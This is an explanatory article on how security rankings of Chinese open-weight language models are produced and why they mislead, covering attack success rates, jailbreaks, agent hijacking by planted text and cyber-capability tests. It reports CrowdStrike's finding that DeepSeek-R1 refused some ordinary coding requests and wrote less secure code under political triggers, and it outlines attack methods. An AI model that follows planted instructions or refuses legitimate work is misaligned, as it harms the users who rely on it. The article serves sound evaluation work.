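# Security comparisons of open-weight Chinese language models: how they are made and how far to trust them

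## What is compared, and who publishes the comparisons

An open-weight language model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies release several of the strongest, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Businesses choose between them largely on price and ability. Security is harder to judge from outside, and various organisations publish tables that rank the models by how well they withstand attack.

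Such a table can show which of the exact model versions tested, run in a particular way, the chosen attacks succeeded against least often. Readers usually want to know something broader, which is which model is safest to build on. How much the table helps them depends on the choices the publisher made in producing it.

The House Homeland Security Committee reported in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models' security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* described wide adoption in the rest of the world too, which may change who relies on whose technology.

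### The developers and their models

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops Qwen. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. The newsletter Interconnects counts Moonshot among the start-ups that Chinese media and investors call "AI tigers", and names Alibaba as a lead investor, so Alibaba has a financial interest in both Qwen and Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019. MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and StepFun also develop models.

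Each of these names refers to more than one model. A *checkpoint* is one exact released version, such as DeepSeek-V3-0324, and a family may contain dozens. Even "R1" is ambiguous, because people also use it for much smaller models trained on the full R1's answers, as the security firm CrowdStrike explains in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

The same checkpoint can also behave differently depending on its *configuration*, meaning how someone runs it: the host, numerical precision, system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), reasoning mode, sampling settings that control randomness, and any added filters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded the weights for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and ran them on its own servers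 at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit, because Z.ai itself seems to serve the 8-bit version. CAISI warned that tests through a company's own online service might give different results, above all on security.

### The vocabulary of an attack

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant built on one of these models, and the model's developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. That trained refusal is a *model-level safeguard*. It is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it, but they can also remove it. If the shop adds a filter that blocks every reply containing the murderer's name, the filter is a *system-level safeguard*, and a second shop that downloads the same model does not get it.

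If a customer words a request so that the model reveals the ending after all, that request is a *jailbreak*. In *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the customer. Here the shop lets the model work as an agent, which reads documents and uses tools on the customer's behalf. A stranger posts a book review that contains a hidden instruction to order twelve copies of the novel. When the customer asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent reads the instruction and places the order.

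A tester can write fifty jailbreaks in advance and send all fifty, unchanged, to every model. Such a fixed collection is an *attack library*. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester instead reads each refusal and rewords the next attempt to suit that model. Both methods need a *judge* to decide what counts as giving the ending away, such as whether a model fails if it reveals that the gardener is innocent. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model.

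The headline number in most comparisons is the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks that the judge scores as successful}}{\text{attacks attempted}} \times 100\%$$

If ten of the fifty jailbreaks get the model to reveal the ending, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. A lower ASR is better for the shop. Some publishers instead count the requests for which at least one jailbreak worked, which can give a very different rate. Suppose a tester asks for the endings of ten novels, tries fifty jailbreaks on each, and succeeds in 60 of the 500 attempts. Counted by attempt, the ASR is 12%. If those 60 successes are spread across six of the ten novels, a publisher who counts by request reports 60% from the same test.

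### Three results that share one name

Publishers report at least three different measurements under the heading of security, and a high score does not mean the same thing in each.

The rankings discussed here compare how well models resist attack: whether a user (jailbreaking) or text planted by a stranger (agent hijacking) can get a model to do something it should refuse. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against both than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

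Other tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched that month. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model is given a flaw and tries to build a working attack from it, with milestones along the way. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

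The institutes also gave the models a simulated company network to break into. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off an alarm.

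A score of 32% is better than 24% for a company that wants a model to probe its own network for holes, but worse for anyone who worries about what strangers will do with a free download. Neither figure helps the bookshop, because neither shows how easily a customer or a planted review can steer its assistant. A capability test can even rank models in the opposite order from a test of resistance, since a model that refused every task would come last in this table but first in a table of refusals. UK AISI / CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

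The figures are also less reliable than they look. Two weeks earlier, CAISI on its own had published a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Neither publication explains the difference of about 2.6 points, which is a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Security comparisons date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites that assessment. Its own tests, run at Anthropic, which sells competing models, also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model finished three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI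 model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

A separate kind of comparison measures the safety of the code that a model writes for an honest user. The main example is CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1. The firm gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt, sometimes specifying whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Tibet. It ran each task five times with each of 121 prompt variants, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model scored the code for vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike checked these scores against a person's on 85 answers and found the scoring model 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

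R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no such addition, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43% (8.2 percentage points on a base of 19%). The firm thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It suspects that political training gave some words negative associations, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

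That experiment involves no attacker. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. A refusal counts in a model's favour in a jailbreak test, but it is a fault for a customer with an ordinary programming job.

### Who publishes

Companies that sell security services or testing tools publish some of the best-known rankings, and worried readers are potential customers for them. These companies include CrowdStrike, Irregular and Holistic AI, a governance firm founded in 2020. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes tests in which Holistic AI attacked DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and a MiniMax model. Rival developers also publish comparisons, as Anthropic did on GLM-5.3.

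Government institutes have published a lot in 2026, much of it on cyber capability. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in that field. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is more useful to someone choosing a model because it covers cyber ability, agent security and safeguards in separate chapters.

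The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, keeps a risk index on which a lower score means a safer system. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #67* used the index to compare DeepSeek-v3.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found a sharp difference. Academics also publish comparisons, some in Chinese to offset the English bias of most testing, and build tests that others run, such as Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench.

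Chinese institutes test Chinese models too. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, published evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from the Qwen family and four from the GLM family. It rated one model's risk "controllable", three low and nine medium. These results are of limited use to buyers because CAICT anonymised most of them, as the translation newsletter ChinAI notes in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitor. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* by Wagner and Lindblad, reported in August 2026 that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold.

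### Why outsiders do the testing

Buyers can't always find such results in the developer's own documentation. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks but, according to CAISI, reported no results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. CAISI published its own results on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release, and anyone could download the model and build on it in the meantime.

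The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. It found them for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. For nine of those, about 1% of the total, the results were available by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. A specific finding on toxicity or refusals could qualify as a safety result, so the nine releases with results by launch day did not necessarily have full risk assessments.

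SemiAnalysis stated several of the count's limits. The count covers 741 product models and 116 research models, and it does not apply a flagship's result to the smaller sizes released with it, so a company that releases many sizes looks worse than one that releases few. For that reason, the firm warned against using the companies' percentages as a safety ranking, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). There is no matching figure for American developers. A company may also test its models without publishing the results. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they test their systems regularly, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, but buyers cannot check unpublished tests or use them to compare models.

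DeepSeek is a partial exception. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the company's technical papers report a jailbreak rate for its model of up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" addresses the problem. If that system runs outside the model on DeepSeek's servers, it is a system-level safeguard, and a business that downloads the weights does not get it.

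Z.ai changed its practice somewhat with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, now includes a result on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks. This result measures cyber capability, so the bookshop cannot use it to judge how well the model resists jailbreaks.

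### The stages of a comparison

Comparisons of resistance to attack go through roughly the same stages no matter who publishes them, and a different decision at any stage can change which model ranks highest.

1. The publisher chooses the checkpoints that will stand for "Qwen" or "DeepSeek".
2. It runs each checkpoint in some configuration, on its own servers or through somebody else's service, with or without added filters.
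3. It attacks the models, from a fixed library or adaptively, and decides how many attempts each model has to withstand.
4. A judge scores the answers, and the publisher turns the scores into an ASR.
5. The publisher tests whether the difference between two models is larger than chance alone would produce. Some skip this.
6. The publisher, or more often the reader, checks the ranking against what other evaluators found.

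## Two published comparisons of DeepSeek and Qwen

In spring 2025, two security companies each compared a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model and reached opposite conclusions. Protect AI's *Qwen2.5-Max Vulnerability Assessment* (2025) found Qwen more secure. PointGuard AI's *DeepSeek or Qwen for Enterprise AI?* rated Qwen riskier. Both companies sell the testing tools they used. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released newer models since, so neither conclusion helps anyone choose a model today. The studies are still useful as examples because they include enough numbers for readers to redo some of the arithmetic.

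### Qwen2.5-Max against DeepSeek-V3-0324

Protect AI used Recon, its own tool for red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Recon can scan a model in two ways. The Attack Library scan sends more than 400 fixed prompts in six categories: evasion, system prompt leak, prompt injection, jailbreak, safety and adversarial suffix. In the Agent scan, a language model plays an attacker and writes attacks tailored to the target.

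The comparison uses only the library. Prompt injection succeeded in 47% of attempts against Qwen2.5-Max and 77% against DeepSeek-V3-0324. For evasion, the rates were 39.4% and 69.2%. The article's text doesn't give both models' rates for the other four categories, but Protect AI concluded that Qwen2.5-Max was more resilient in all of them. The library examples in the article are all requests that a user types to get harmful instructions, so "prompt injection" here probably doesn't mean agent hijacking.

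Protect AI summarized the result as an ASR almost 25% higher against DeepSeek, which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The scan of Qwen2.5-Max produced 140 successful attacks out of some 400, an ASR of about 35%. DeepSeek's overall ASR was therefore about 44% (35 × 1.25) if the increase is relative, or about 60% if it is 25 percentage points. Over 400 prompts, the relative increase amounts to 35 more successful attacks and the percentage-point increase to 100 more.

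The category rates fit 60% better, because both published gaps are about 30 points wide. A rough check is also possible, because Protect AI's article says that nearly 48% of the successful attacks on Qwen2.5-Max were prompt injections, which would be about 67 of the 140. If 67 successes represent a 47% success rate, the library held about 143 prompt-injection attacks. DeepSeek failed 77% of those, or about 110, which is 43 more than Qwen. A relative increase of 25% would mean only 35 more successes across the whole library. DeepSeek would therefore have to do better than Qwen in the remaining categories combined, which contradicts the claim that Qwen did better in every category.

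This check works only if the 48% is correct, and it may be a slip. It would be something of a coincidence for prompt injection's share of all successes to be 48% when the success rate within the category is 47%. The article then gives evasion and jailbreaks a "similar" success rate of around 40%, so the 48% may also be a success rate. In that case, nobody outside the company can tell how many prompt-injection attacks the library held. The 60% figure would still be more likely, because for the overall gap to be as small as 9 points, prompt injection and evasion together could make up no more than about 30% of the library, even if the two models tied on everything else.

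Johnivan's (2025) press article, *Benchmarks Find ‘DeepSeek-V3-0324 Is More Vulnerable Than Qwen2.5-Max’*, repeated both the 25% and the 48% without settling what they meant. He added that the two models gave similar results in the other categories, where Protect AI claims Qwen did better. If he is right and the overall gap was 25 points, prompt injection and evasion must have made up about five sixths of the library.

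Protect AI also gave Qwen2.5-Max a risk score of 35 out of 100, in the "medium" band (30 to 60). This score is easy to confuse with the model's ASR of 35%, but it combines the ASR with the severity of the prompts and the complexity of the techniques, so the match may be a coincidence. More than 94 of the 140 successful attacks counted as critical or high severity. The text gives no risk score for DeepSeek-V3-0324, so the ASR is the only overall basis for the ranking.

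#### A closed model in one column

This study has a more basic problem for anyone choosing between open-weight models, because Qwen2.5-Max is not open-weight. Protect AI says so, and Alibaba Cloud calls the model proprietary. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at its launch that, unlike the other Qwen models, it was closed source, and that Alibaba offered it through its cloud interface and a chat website.

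Protect AI's study compares Qwen2.5-Max, a hosted product, with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model that anyone can download. If Alibaba filtered the traffic to Qwen2.5-Max, the attacks it blocked counted in the model's favour, and an outside tester could not tell these from the model's own refusals. Protect AI does not say whether any filters were active or who hosted DeepSeek-V3-0324 for the test. A business that downloads one of the open Qwen models gets different weights from those in the study, so it may learn very little from the result about the model it will run.

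#### The attacks that the comparison left out

Protect AI did run the adaptive Agent scan on Qwen2.5-Max. People wrote five of the scan's 17 goals, and the tool generated the other 12. The five written by people concerned cybercrime, and the agent achieved four of them. That rate is not directly comparable with the much lower 35%, because it is per goal and the 35% is per prompt.

The company deliberately left this scan out of the comparison. The scan's agent invents new attacks each time, so two models rarely face attacks similar enough to compare, and the company considers the agent better suited to testing a particular application. The reasoning is sound, since a model that happens to face harder attacks may fail more often without being less secure. As a result, though, the ranking does not cover adaptive attacks.

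It is also unclear how the library scan counted a success. Palo Alto Networks, which announced in 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, has published the current rules for its own attack-library tool. According to its *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the tool runs each prompt several times, counts the attack as one success if any attempt works, and leaves out requests that end in an error. If the tool runs a prompt five times, an attack that works one time in five has about a two-in-three chance of counting as a success. Recon may have counted differently in April 2025.

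Protect AI may have used slightly different prompts on Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-V3-0324 if it scanned them in different weeks. According to a product listing on SoftwareOne, a software marketplace, Recon's library holds more than 450 attacks and is updated weekly. The article gives only one figure for the number of attacks, "400+".

### DeepSeek-R1 against a mathematics model

PointGuard AI, then called AppSOC, published its comparison in eight categories. A lower failure rate is better in each. The descriptions in the table below draw partly on the news site Dark Reading's account of the firm's earlier tests. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes.

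| Category | What counts as a failure | "Qwen-2.5" | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaking | The model gives in to a prompt meant to get round its safeguards | 82.0% | 37.6% |
| Prompt injection | A prompt makes it ignore its guardrails, leak data or misbehave | 1.2% | 57.1% |
| Malware generation | It writes malicious code | 75.4% | 96.7% |
| Supply chain | It recommends invented or unsafe software packages | 6.3% | 5.8% |
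| Toxicity | It produces harmful or offensive text | 39.4% | 14.8% |
| Glitches | Unusual tokens set off odd behaviour | 85.6% | 1.0% |
| Training data leakage | It reveals data from its training | 0.7% | 32.7% |
| Hallucination | It gives false or made-up information | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| **Overall risk score** | | **9.0 / 10** | **8.4 / 10** |

DeepSeek-R1 has the lower failure rate in five categories and Qwen in three. PointGuard AI lists supply chain security among Qwen's strengths, but in its own figures Qwen's failure rate there is half a point higher than DeepSeek-R1's. The firm advised businesses against using either model.

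#### Which Qwen, and which DeepSeek

PointGuard AI's article calls the Qwen model "Qwen-2.5" in its headline and summary, but the text identifies it as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, the Qwen team says the Math series is mainly for solving math problems in English and Chinese and recommends against using it for anything else. PointGuard AI repeats this warning, then judges the model as a candidate for general business use.

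Besides being small, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, according to the Qwen team, which makes it an even odder choice. A base model continues a piece of text and serves as a starting point for further training. The version for chatting is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests during the training that turns a base model into a chat model, so an 82% failure rate on jailbreaks is not very surprising in a base model. It is also weak evidence about the Qwen models that a business would normally consider.

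DeepSeek-R1 is a general-purpose model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The total is almost 450 times that of the Qwen model. The rates in the table appear to come from a copy of R1 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. PointGuard AI tested that copy with and without Azure's content filters. Seven of the failure rates without filters, and the overall score of 8.4, are identical to those in the comparison with Qwen.

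PointGuard AI's earlier article, *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model*, reported that "DeepSeek-R1" failed 91% of the jailbreak tests and 86% of the prompt-injection tests, but a caption names the model as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This is one of the small models that share R1's name, and DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, according to OpenRouter's *R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B*. If the caption is right, the "DeepSeek" in the earlier test was built from the "Qwen" in the firm's later comparison. That Qwen model failed 1.2% of the prompt-injection tests and the DeepSeek model built from it failed 86%, so further training can matter a great deal even when size and starting weights are the same, though the firm may also have changed its tests in between.

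The accounts of the earlier test do not agree either. Dark Reading reported 6,400 tests, an overall score of 8.3 and a median failure rate of around 46% across what appear to be nine categories. PointGuard AI gives the same score but lists six categories, all with failure rates of 68% or more. Dark Reading also gives a rate of 86.7% for writing virus code. If both accounts were right, at least seven of the nine rates would be 68% or higher, so the median could not be 46%.

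#### What the risk score measures

The two overall scores do not come from attacks alone. AppSOC's *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Security Testing* lists four components:

- **Security** covers the vulnerabilities and other issues found in testing.
- **Compliance** covers the publisher's location, the licence and information about the training data.
- **Operations** covers exposure to networks and where the model came from.
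- **Adoption** covers downloads, likes and problems that users have reported.

In the earlier test, "DeepSeek-R1" scored 9.8 for security, 9.0 for compliance, 6.7 for operations and 3.4 for adoption, with an overall score of 8.3. The plain average of the four is 7.2, so the firm must weight some components more than others.

The overall score hardly reacts to how often attacks succeed, as the firm's three sets of results under the name DeepSeek-R1 make plain.

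| | Earlier test | On Azure, no filters | On Azure, with filters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaking | 91% | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Prompt injection | 86% | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Malware generation | 93% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Supply chain | 72% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Toxicity | 68% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Hallucination | 81% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Plain average of the six | 82% | 44% | 25% |
| **Overall risk score** | **8.3** | **8.4** | **8.3** |

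The average failure rate falls by more than two thirds across the table, while the risk score stays within a tenth of a point. AppSOC's *DeepSeek with & without Azure Guardrails* described the results on Azure as "similar" to those of the versions the firm had downloaded from DeepSeek, although the jailbreak rates in these first two columns are 53 points apart.

Qwen's score is 0.6 higher than DeepSeek's. PointGuard AI attributes this to jailbreaks, toxicity and instability, yet much larger changes in DeepSeek-R1's failure rates moved its score by only 0.1. Part of the gap may come from components unrelated to resisting attacks, but readers cannot tell because the article does not break down either score.

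### How the mix of tests can reverse the ranking

The eight failure rates are more informative than the scores, but ranking the models requires combining them. The simplest way is to weight every category equally. The averages below are simple means of the published rates, and PointGuard AI uses a different method to calculate its score.

Across all eight categories, Qwen's average failure rate is 43.5% and DeepSeek-R1's is 37.0%, so Qwen appears worse, in line with the published verdict. Without the glitch category, the ranking reverses, with Qwen's average falling to 37.5% and DeepSeek's rising to 42.2%. The category has this effect because the two models' failure rates differ by 84.6 points there, the widest gap in the table.

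Besides glitches, a reader could reasonably leave out hallucination and bad package recommendations, which are real faults but can occur with no attacker present. Across the five remaining categories (jailbreaking, prompt injection, malware, toxicity and training data leakage), the average failure rates are 39.7% for Qwen and 47.8% for DeepSeek. Adding a category could also change the result. The Azure test included requests for virus code, which DeepSeek-R1 fulfilled 93.3% of the time, but the comparison with Qwen has no such category. If it had, and DeepSeek had failed at the same rate, Qwen would have needed to fail more than about 41% of those tests to keep the worse average.

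The same thing happens within a single overall ASR, because a category with more prompts counts for more. Suppose a tester uses only jailbreaks and prompt injections, and $j$ is the share of jailbreaks. The two models come out level when

$$82.0j + 1.2(1-j) = 37.6j + 57.1(1-j)$$

which gives $j \approx 0.56$. With 50 jailbreaks and 50 prompt injections, Qwen's ASR is 41.6% and DeepSeek's is 47.4%, so Qwen ranks as safer. With 60 jailbreaks and 40 prompt injections, the figures are 49.7% and 45.4%, and DeepSeek ranks as safer. Moving ten prompts out of a hundred from one category to the other is enough to change the winner.

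Even that tipping point depends on which of PointGuard AI's publications is correct. In one version, from PointGuard AI and the trade news site Information Security Buzz, Azure's filters cut R1's failure rate on prompt injection from 57.1% to 40%. *Testing DeepSeek-R1 vs. Qwen-2.5*, the PointGuard AI page where readers request the full report, gives the same two numbers but says the filters made prompt injection worse. If that page were right, the rate without filters would be 40%, and the ranking would reverse when jailbreaks made up about 47% of the tests instead of 56%.

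Changing the mix of attacks can reverse a ranking only if each model does better than the other in at least one category. If Qwen2.5-Max really did beat DeepSeek-V3-0324 in all six categories in Recon's library, it would win under any mix, as long as both models faced the same one, though the size of its lead would vary. This makes the claim about "all categories" more valuable than the 25% figure, and readers could check it if they had the rates for all six. The two models would face different mixes if a tool dropped requests that ended in errors and one model's host produced more errors on certain attacks.

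The right mix depends on who will use the model. The bookshop, for instance, has good reason to care about jailbreaks and toxicity, but much less to care whether its assistant can write malware. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, before testing, testers should specify a threat model that states what counts as a successful attack, how the harmful requests are distributed and what resources the attacker has. The ASR then estimates how often attacks of that kind would succeed. Without a threat model, the weight of each category depends on how many prompts the tester happened to collect for it.

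### The questions the two studies raise

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing, and the rates must measure those quantities accurately. They illustrate a failure of the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

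The comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has this kind of fault if the aim is to choose a general assistant, because the Qwen model is a base model for mathematics. Testing it with more prompts would measure its failure rates more precisely but would not show how a general Qwen model behaves. The first question is therefore which checkpoint each name refers to, and whether a buyer would use it for the job in question.

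The study of Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-V3-0324 comes closer to meeting the condition, since both are general-purpose models and both were tested with Recon's library. But it leaves more questions about the test setup, including whether Alibaba's service filtered any prompts or answers, who hosted DeepSeek, and whether both models were tested on the same version of the library with the same number of attempts at each prompt. It is also unclear whether the ranking would hold if an attacker could adapt.

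It is also unclear whether either study meets the second condition. Neither comparison gives the number of tests in each category, so readers cannot estimate how much chance might have affected the rates. Neither reports its judge's error rate, or whether that rate was the same for DeepSeek and Qwen. According to SoftwareOne's listing, Recon uses trained language models to detect successful attacks. A detector that misreads one model's style of answer more often than the other's could create a false gap between their rates or hide a real one.

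## Choosing the model versions and how they are run

"DeepSeek" and "Qwen" each name a family of models, so a tester has to choose one checkpoint and decide where and with what settings to run it. The attack success rate (ASR) applies to that combination. Some of these choices change the rate by a percentage point or two, and others by 30 points or more.

### Which release

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from Chinese and American developers. The team, mostly from research institutes in Beijing, sent each model harmful requests, first plainly and then with five jailbreak methods. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) for the basic content tests, which cover areas such as privacy, crime and hate speech.

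| Checkpoint | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.67% | 4.67% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.67% | 8.80% |
| Qwen3-max-2026-01-23 | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |

Speciale is a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning. It complied with plain harmful requests more often than V3.2 complied with jailbroken ones.

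A publisher could compare either DeepSeek model with any of the three Qwen models in this table and call the result "DeepSeek against Qwen". DeepSeek wins one of the six pairings, V3.2 against Qwen3-max, by about 1.5 points, and loses the other five by 0.8 to 41 points. The attacks and the judge are the same throughout, so which one wins depends only on the checkpoints chosen.

The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, each tried with five jailbreaks, for 1,500 attempts per model. V3.2 would then have failed 144 times, Qwen3-235B 132 times and Speciale 680 times. Chance could easily explain the difference of 12 failures between V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, but not the more than 500 additional failures by Speciale.

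Tong and colleagues attribute Speciale's result to a trade-off in which training for reasoning reduces safety. That may be right, but the two rates aren't enough to show it, because DeepSeek may simply have given Speciale less refusal training.

The newest release is not always the most resistant. Kimi's ASR fell from 18% to under 1% between K2 and K2.5, but the oldest of the three Qwen models has the lowest ASR of the three. A buyer with an old result therefore can't assume that the developer's newer models are more resistant.

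### Models from different generations

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. The five larger Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.6 and 99.5 out of 100 on resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better), while DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8.

The DeepSeek model in this comparison is R1-0528, from May 2025, while Qwen3.5 belongs to a later generation. By the time *aiXamine* came out in August 2026, DeepSeek had released V3.2 and V4 Pro. The 47-point gap may be accurate for the checkpoints tested, but it is a poor guide to how the two companies' current models compare. When Tong and colleagues tested models closer in age, V3.2's ASR was within 1.5 points of each Qwen3 model's, though on different attacks.

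Deniz and colleagues ran the Qwen models on their own machines but reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting models, with any content filters left on. Filters would have raised R1's score, so they can't explain its low score.

R1 nevertheless scored slightly higher overall in the study, with 76.9 against 76.3 for the best Qwen3.5 model. It did much better on privacy (84.7 against 48.4) and refused fewer harmless requests.

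The labels in the study's ranking also need checking, because they don't give the full model names. According to its appendix, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. All three are the smaller, cheaper members of their families.

### Size, and models that share a name

The smallest versions of Qwen3.5 score much lower on jailbreaks than the larger ones. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 98.6 and the one with 122 billion scored 99.2, but the 2-billion version scored 62.8 and the 0.8-billion version 54.5. If the bookshop reads that Qwen3.5 scores 99 and installs the 2-billion version because it runs on a cheap computer, it gets a model whose score is much closer to R1's than to 99.

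*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) found a similar drop in the previous generation. With reasoning switched off, attacks that add a computer-generated string of characters to a request succeeded 73.3% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B, 5.6% against Qwen3-1.7B, and about 1% against Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

Above a few billion parameters, size seems to matter less. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports ASRs of 76.3%, 82.0% and 78.0% for DeepSeek models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on one type of harmful request, and suggests that larger models are easier to attack. The figures hardly support this, since the largest model had a lower ASR than the middle one. Size was probably not the only difference either, because the three sizes match those of small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, and those models do not all share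 the same base model.

Training a small model on a larger one's answers is called *distillation*. In jailbreak tests by Deniz and colleagues, three models distilled from R1 scored 43.9, 46.3 and 59.4, while the full R1-0528 scored 51.8. So a result for "R1" can be higher or lower than the result for the distilled version that a business installs.

The study's most dramatic finding about distillation is a fall in "adversarial robustness", from 56.9 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 2.6 for the version distilled from R1. This score measures how accurately a model does language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, after the wording has been altered. On jailbreaks, the same two models differ by only 11.5 points. The distilled model also scored just 10 on classifying the sentiment of restyled texts, where guessing between two labels would give about 50. It may often have failed to answer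 in a form that the scorer could read, which would be a different fault from being easy to manipulate.

Specialised models raise the same difficulty, as when PointGuard AI tested a base model for mathematics under the name "Qwen-2.5".

### Reasoning on or off

Users can switch reasoning on or off in Qwen3 without changing the weights, so researchers can test that setting on its own. Yang tested it with four kinds of jailbreak and 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.

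| Type of jailbreak | Qwen3-4B, off | Qwen3-4B, on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer-generated suffix | 1.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Example of a harmful answer | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 49.2% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 40.2% |
| Text posing as the model's own | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

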